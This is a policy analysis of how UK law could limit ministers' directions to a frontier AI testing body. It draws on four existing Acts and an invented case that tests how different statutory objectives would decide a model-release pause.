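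As a compromise, the body could publish a recommendation, which the minister would accept or reject in writing within a few days. Voters would know who had made the decision, and the minister could not pretend that the evidence was better than it was. The weakness is that a developer could release an open-weight model during those days, and nobody could recall it. The body might therefore need the power to impose a short pause, which ministers could choose to extend. That would make the body a regulator, which the Tony Blair Institute thinks AISI should not become, so Parliament might prefer to give the power to someone else.

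### How four Acts limit directions

Parliament has often had to divide decisions between ministers and an expert body. The table compares powers of direction in four Acts.

| Act and body | What ministers may order | Main limit | Procedure in the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 12: Health and Safety Executive | Almost anything about its functions | Nothing on enforcement "in any particular case" | None |
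| Energy Act 2013, section 92: ONR | How it uses its functions | Nothing on a regulatory function "in a particular case", except in "exceptional circumstances relating to national security" | Lay the direction before Parliament or, if an exceptional one is too secret, a note that it exists and its date |
| Food Standards Act 1999, section 24: Food Standards Agency | Steps to remedy a failure of duty, or to implement an international agreement | For the remedies, a "serious failure" | Consult the agency, publish the direction and, for a failure, summarise the reasons |
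| Bank of England Act 1998, section 19: Bank of England | Monetary policy | Only in the public interest and in "extreme economic circumstances" | Consult the governor and get both Houses' approval within 28 days; the order ends after three months |

These powers seem to be more for emergencies or for show than for regular use. The Treasury is not known to have used its power over monetary policy, even in the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic. The UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2025), the eleventh annual report to Parliament on ministers' powers over ONR, lists appointments and documents for 2024–25 but no section 92 direction. ONR's *Other agreements*, which lists the notices and directions ONR has received, does not include one either. No section 24 direction to the Food Standards Agency is well known. It is unclear whether ministers have used section 12 to direct the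 Health and Safety Executive, partly because the section does not require them to publish directions.

Section 12 of the 1974 Act, in *Part I Health, Safety and Welfare in connection with Work*, stops ministers from directing enforcement in a particular case. This protects a factory owner from a minister who wants a prosecution, and the public from a minister who wants to prevent one. Because the rule covers only enforcement, a minister could still order the Health and Safety Executive to abandon a piece of research. The 2013 Act's equivalent, in *Part 3 Nuclear Regulation*, covers regulatory functions, which is wider but still might not include a voluntary test of an AI model. An AI Act that copied either phrase could leave a testing body with almost no protection, so such an Act would have to mention tests, findings and publication.

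There are also very few frontier developers. A general order to the Health and Safety Executive affects thousands of workplaces, so it is hard for a minister to use one to favour a particular company. An order to an AI body to postpone tests of models above a certain size might sound general but apply to only one company. Parliament could ban any direction whose main effect is on one developer or model.

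A less obvious problem is that both Acts let ministers modify the regulator's functions by direction. Ministers cannot use the general power to give ONR or the Health and Safety Executive a wholly new function, but they can apparently take one away without a new Act, since both Acts refer to functions of which an earlier direction has "deprived" the regulator. If an AI Act had the same clause, a minister could remove the study of loss of control from the body's work without changing its safety objective.

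Fingleton's taskforce wanted ministers to settle the argument about acceptable risk by using section 92 to direct ONR to presume that a site had done enough once it had reduced a risk to a broadly acceptable level, unless there were strong reasons to think otherwise. ONR has not received this direction. It would set a general rule and leave individual decisions to ONR, so it seems to be a proper use of the section.

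In March 2026 UK ministers took a gentler first step, promising an independent expert panel to define the terms and reserving "additional action" in case the result fell short. They did not change the scientific model or the legal dose limits. ONR then consulted on new safety principles until 18 September and expected to finish them in December (39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026)).

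In the *Prime Minister's strategic steer to the nuclear sector* (UK government, 2025), Starmer had already asked regulators to work faster while "maintaining the independence of individual regulatory decisions". ONR's corporate plan (2026) cites the steer as a reason for the sector's growing momentum. So ministers have obtained a good deal of change without issuing a direction, though ONR knew throughout that they could.

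Under the *Food Standards Act 1999*, ministers can direct the Food Standards Agency to remedy a failure of duty, but they cannot order it to do something just because they would prefer it. The *Food Standards Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* confirm that this power "relates only to serious failures by the Agency". If the agency disobeys a direction, ministers can carry it out themselves and, with the agreement of the devolved authorities, remove all the agency's members.

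This is probably the best of the four models for an AI body, because it lets ministers intervene when the body has stopped doing its job but gives them little control while it is doing it. One weakness is that the minister decides, subject to the courts, whether there has been a serious failure. Another is that ministers could, in principle, change what they expect of the agency and then order it to comply. They approve the agency's statement of general objectives and practices, and can modify it after consulting the agency. The agency must pay due regard to that statement, and a serious failure to do so is a ground for a direction.

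**Extreme circumstances.** Before 1998, the Treasury could give the Bank of England any directions it thought necessary in the public interest after consulting the governor, under a 1946 Act described in the Bank's account of its charter. *Part II Monetary Policy* of the Bank of England Act 1998 allows such orders on monetary policy only in an emergency. While an order is in force, the Bank's monetary policy objectives are suspended, so the Treasury does not have to pretend that it is still aiming for price stability.

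Tax Research UK's *Bank of England independence is just a charade* (2020) argues that the Bank is independent only as long as it does what the Treasury wants, and that section 19 proves it. The Bank of England's history of its objectives mentions the opposite complaint, that independence gives responsibility to "unelected technocrats". Section 19 is a fair answer to that complaint, since it lets elected ministers take control when it matters most. The charge that independence is a charade also has some force, because even an unused power can make people cautious. But to use this power, a chancellor would have to declare an economic emergency and win votes in both Houses. That would probably alarm the markets, so the threat would be hard to carry out over an ordinary disagreement about interest rates.

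### What the safeguards can and cannot do

Written reasons make a direction easier to challenge. In *Padfield*, the minister lost because his reasons showed that he was defeating the purpose of the Act. A court can still intervene if a minister gives no reasons, but the body or a charity challenging the direction has to guess what the minister was trying to do. Reasons also help a later minister decide whether a direction is still needed.

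Consultation gives the body a chance to point out mistakes before they do harm. It protects the body's independence only if the public can later read what the body said, since a minister can hear an objection and then ignore it. An Act could require ministers to publish the body's response with the direction.

Laying a direction before Parliament informs MPs but does not require them to act. This requirement is most useful when ministers cannot avoid it. Section 92 handles secret directions to ONR about particular cases well, because MPs at least learn that a direction exists and when the minister gave it. The cyber bill would let ministers withhold a national security direction from Parliament completely. Because an AI body's work often involves national security, a rule like the cyber bill's could leave MPs unaware of directions they might otherwise question.

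Time limits work less well for AI than for interest rates. If the Treasury gives the Bank a bad order, the Bank can reverse the policy three months later, though some of the damage will remain. But a minister's order not to test an AI model before its release may take full effect within a week. Parliament has 28 days to approve a monetary policy order, and the same deadline here would be too late to prevent this. Parliament would do better to ban orders that stop a test or hide a finding, and use time limits for orders that add work or delay the publication of details.

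A protected right to publish would cover most of the remaining cases. The Food Standards Agency can publish its advice to ministers and other information it holds, after considering whether confidentiality outweighs the public interest. Section 25 of its Act lets ministers relax other laws that would prevent publication. A similar right for an AI body should extend to any direction it receives, except for details that would help an attacker. Ministers could still reject the body's advice, but they would know that the public could read it.

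Safeguards that are not in an Act can disappear quickly. Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* explains that ONR answered to the Department for Work and Pensions rather than the energy department so that nobody could divert it from independence and safety. The energy department, which also promotes new nuclear power stations, took over responsibility for ONR in August 2026, and Parliament did not have to pass an Act for this.

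Parliament's access to AISI also depends on goodwill. On 7 September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation. The letter gives no reason for the delay, and ministers may have had nothing to do with it. Such a delay would be harder to excuse if the body had a duty to give evidence when a select committee asked, without needing a minister's permission.

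## How would different wordings decide the same case?

If a frontier AI body had strong evidence that a new model was dangerous, it could lawfully delay the release under almost any wording of its objectives. The wording matters more when the evidence is weak, or when the body would rather allow the release. The invented case below tests four short draft clauses.

### The invented case

In a hypothetical case, Parliament has set up a body that can demand a model from a developer, publish its findings and pause the model's UK release for up to 28 days. An American company plans to release a new model next week. In the body's tests, the model attacks a well-defended practice network 12 times and breaks in every time without human help. The testers also find a way past the company's safeguards within two days. The body's scientists want the full 28 days so that the company can repair the safeguards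 and the National Cyber Security Centre can warn hospitals and power companies.

The company replies that a delay would deprive Britain of investment and access. It may build a planned £1 billion data centre in another country and release its next model in Britain last. In the published priorities, the minister stresses early access to the best models. The body must have regard to those priorities, but the minister cannot give it orders about a particular model.

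Twelve successes out of 12 is strong evidence, because a model that broke in 70% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row in only about 1.4% of such tests.

Recent events resemble parts of this story. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a developer could fairly object that the version released to the public would be safer. That objection doesn't apply to the invented case, because the testers there got past the safeguards.

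The minister's priorities are realistic too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposed a legal duty to test models before release because Britain might lose access to them. But Narayan told Parliament in October that the government's "first responsibility" was to protect the public, and that it could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks. A real statement of priorities might well include both concerns.

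### Safety and security alone

> The body must seek to reduce the risk of serious harm to the public from frontier AI, including harm to national security.

The body must consider how likely serious harm is and how much a pause would reduce it. It must also consider the minister's priorities, but a minister's statement cannot add a purpose to the Act. The body can therefore give weight to early access only where it affects safety.

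The people who defend networks use the same models as the people who attack them. Smith gives the example of a flaw found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites. A pause that kept the new model from defenders for a month would therefore create a safety risk of its own. The body could reduce this risk by letting the company supply the model to vetted security firms during the pause.

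The body could lawfully order the full pause, a shorter one, or a release to vetted users first. It could also allow the release on time if it genuinely thought a public warning would protect people well enough, because a duty to "seek to reduce" risk does not require it to stop every dangerous product. But it could not allow the release to save the data centre.

The company could argue in court that 28 days was longer than the repairs needed, or that the pause interfered disproportionately with its business. A judge would probably defer to the scientists if they had explained why they chose 28 days. A charity would have a stronger case than the company if the body gave in and its board minutes showed that it did so because of the data centre, since it would have used its discretion for a purpose outside the Act. If the minutes recorded only safety reasons, the charity would struggle to prove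 that purpose.

The minister could criticise the body, ask to meet its chair or propose a change in the law. The minister could not rewrite the priorities in time, because the pause would end after 28 days and consultation alone would last at least 40 under a procedure like Ofcom's.

### Adding a duty to have regard to growth

> In pursuing that objective, the body must have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth.

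Under this wording, the body must consider the data centre for its own sake. A careful director would ask the company whether it had signed any contracts, and why delaying a model by one month should change where it built a data centre that would last for decades. She would also consider what a successful attack on a hospital or a power company would cost the economy.

After doing that, the body could still order the full pause. The added words affect what it may do more than what it must do. For instance, if the last two weeks of the pause would add only a little protection, the body could cut them and openly give the investment as one of its reasons.

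The company would win in court if the body had ignored or misunderstood its evidence about investment. The body would then have to decide again, and could reach the same decision with a better board paper. A charity would find a shorter pause harder to challenge than it would under the first clause, because the body may now take investment into account. The charity would have to show that the body had stopped pursuing safety, or that the choice was irrational.

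If the Act allowed ministers to issue guidance on growth, the minister could use it to state that early access to AI causes growth. The company could then cite both the guidance and the published priorities in its letters to the body. The body would not have to change its decision, but its staff would have to address these two additional documents while the model remained unreleased.

### Adding a secondary innovation objective

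> So far as is reasonably possible while pursuing that objective, the body must advance the development and use of frontier AI in the UK.

Under this clause, the body must look for a way to protect people that delays the model less. Suppose its scientists think that giving the model to vetted security firms at once, and to everyone else after 28 days, would be as safe as keeping it from everybody. With the safety objective alone, the body could choose either plan. With this clause, it would need a good reason to reject the vetted release, such as a risk that one of the firms would leak access. It could not release the model to everyone on time, because its own tests show that this would be much more dangerous.

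The company's best argument would be that the body never considered the vetted release, or never asked whether ten days would be enough for the repairs. A judge can assess that without knowing much about hacking, so the company would have a better chance than if it disputed the test results. A charity would also have a definite argument if the body's papers showed that, for the sake of innovation, it had preferred a plan it considered less safe, because that would break the ranking in the Act.

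The minister's priorities would carry more weight than under the first two clauses, because "early access" reasonably describes what the secondary objective requires. The minister could also ask for yearly figures on how many days the body's tests had delayed each release, which would reward speed over thoroughness.

All this assumes that the objective covers decisions about individual models. If Parliament limited it to general policies, as it did for the financial regulators, the company could not rely on it directly to challenge this pause.

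### An unranked list

> The body must seek to promote the safety of frontier AI, national security, innovation and economic growth.

The body must consider all four aims, and may then do almost anything it can explain. It could order the full pause or a vetted release. It could also allow release to everyone on schedule and state openly that the data centre was worth the risk. That last decision would probably be lawful if the body had understood the danger and the decision was not irrational.

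The company could sue, arguing that the body had given too little weight to innovation, or the charity could sue, arguing that it had given too little to safety. Either claim would probably fail, because a judge would find that Parliament had left the body to decide how much weight to give each.

The minister gains most from this clause. Because Parliament has not ranked the four aims, the minister can publish a priority for early access, and the body can follow it without departing from its Act. A director who objected could point out that safety and security are two of the aims, but she could not claim that the law required her to put them first. A later minister could publish the opposite priority, and the body could lawfully follow that too.

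The list would also affect a body with no power to pause anything. Its scientists would still have to report 12 successes out of 12, but its managers could consider the effect on investment when deciding how soon to publish the result and how plainly to explain it.

### The same case with weak evidence

Now change one fact. The model breaks into the practice network once in 12 attempts, and everything else stays the same.

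The body can learn very little from this result. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about an 11% chance of at least one success in 12. A model that succeeds in a third of attempts has about a 5% chance of at most one success in 12. Both success rates are plausible, and the second model would be much more useful to a criminal. The sensible response is to run more tests, so the body has to decide whether the public should have the model in the meantime.

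| Clause | Could the body still order a pause? | Company's best argument against a pause | Charity's best argument against a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security alone | Yes, for long enough to run more tests | One success does not show a serious risk | The body treated uncertainty as proof of safety |
| With regard to growth | Yes, if it explains why a possible danger justifies a likely cost | The body did not consider the cost properly | The body let a doubtful promise of investment decide the matter |
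| With a secondary innovation objective | Yes, if testing after the release would be clearly less safe | The body could have gone on testing while people used the model | The body knew that waiting was safer |
| Unranked list | Yes, but it could as easily refuse | The body overlooked one of the four aims | The same |

The secondary objective makes the most difference here, and how the company releases the model becomes important. If customers use the model through the company's own computers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model if later tests go badly. Testing after release might then be almost as safe as testing before it, so the body would have to consider it seriously. If the company publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall them, which gives the body a much stronger reason to wait.

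A body with only a safety objective would probably pause the model in both situations. The pause would be lawful, but for a closed model it might well be a mistake. The director would get the blame for a cyber-attack but not for a needless delay, which is a serious argument for requiring her to consider what would be lost by waiting.

Weak results also go out of date. According to AISI, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at the network that GPT-6 Astra later solved in every completed run. This supports testing the next model early, but it doesn't justify holding back a model that usually fails.

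### Have British rules delayed new models?

The invented company's threat about access has some basis in fact, because developers have sometimes released models late in Britain or not at all. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose figures Smith cited in criticising the cyber bill's AI amendment, has tried to measure how often this happens and why.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each release with the one in the US and gives the most likely reason for any delay, based on public sources. In the UK, 7% of releases were late or missing, which is about 26 models in eight years, compared with 11% in the EU.

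Meta accounted for a large share of the delays, with rates of about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU. The UK never waited for the model then ranked highest on an index of AI capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could build software with the model from the start. Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026 the researchers found none for publicly released models, but companies offered several models only to selected organisations.

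The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. The 68 seem to include some models twice, once for the EU and once for the UK. Data protection law was the main regulatory cause, especially its rules about training on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have had more trouble than text-only models. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

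The "regulatory friction" that Smith blames was real, but it did not come from safety testing. Most of the delays came from rules about personal data, which an innovation objective for an AI testing body would not change.

The comparison between Britain and the EU gives more support to the case for an innovation objective. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. A regulator's conduct can therefore matter as much as its rules, and objectives might influence conduct. But the British regulator's duty to consider innovation cannot explain the difference, because it took effect only in August 2025. The older growth duty might have helped, though that is a guess.

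The study has not been through formal peer review, and companies that miss a launch date may prefer to blame regulators in public. Measuring delays as a percentage of releases gives a minor model the same weight as a leading one. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but regulators could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, after the study's period ended. The effect of a law like the one in the invented case is still unknown.

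Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to consider delays to model access when they design AI rules. This is good advice for Parliament when it decides how long a pause may last, but it doesn't mean the body itself needs an objective to avoid delays.

### The case for an innovation objective for frontier AI

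An innovation objective written for frontier AI would suit the body better than a general growth duty. AI testers know how long a test takes and whether a vetted release would be safe, but little about where companies build data centres. Parliament could tell the body to help people in Britain use new models as early as is safe. In the invented case, the body would then have to consider the vetted release carefully and could mostly ignore the threat about the data centre.

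The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could raise British labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. A month's delay to one model would cost a tiny part of that. Repeated delays could cost much more, particularly if British firms fell behind competitors who always had the newer model.

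The committee interprets the same figures differently. It argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that the recent incidents with AI agents have damaged that trust. If so, a body that reports dangers plainly already helps innovation and needs no separate instruction to promote it. The argument is plausible, but it applies more to hospitals and banks, which need to trust what they buy, than to a student who wants the newest chatbot.

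A pro-innovation objective is also unlikely to secure access to new models. Britain's most serious recent difficulty came from the US government. Kelly reports that in September a senior US official defended the request to keep new models from AISI on the grounds that "they're American companies", and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

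An innovation objective might slightly ease Reynolds's worry about legal powers over developers by assuring companies that the body would not delay them without good reason. Constantin reports a related fear among officials that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. But the companies would probably care more about how long a pause could last and who could see their models. Parliament could address those concerns by setting deadlines for tests and requiring the body to consider a vetted release before ordering a full pause. The invented company would then get most of the benefit of a secondary objective, and the minister would have no second purpose on which to base a direction.

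Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, answers Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and he is right about the law. But whether a company accepts those terms depends on how much its British customers are worth to it. A company that expects 28-day pauses to become normal elsewhere has less reason to leave Britain over one.
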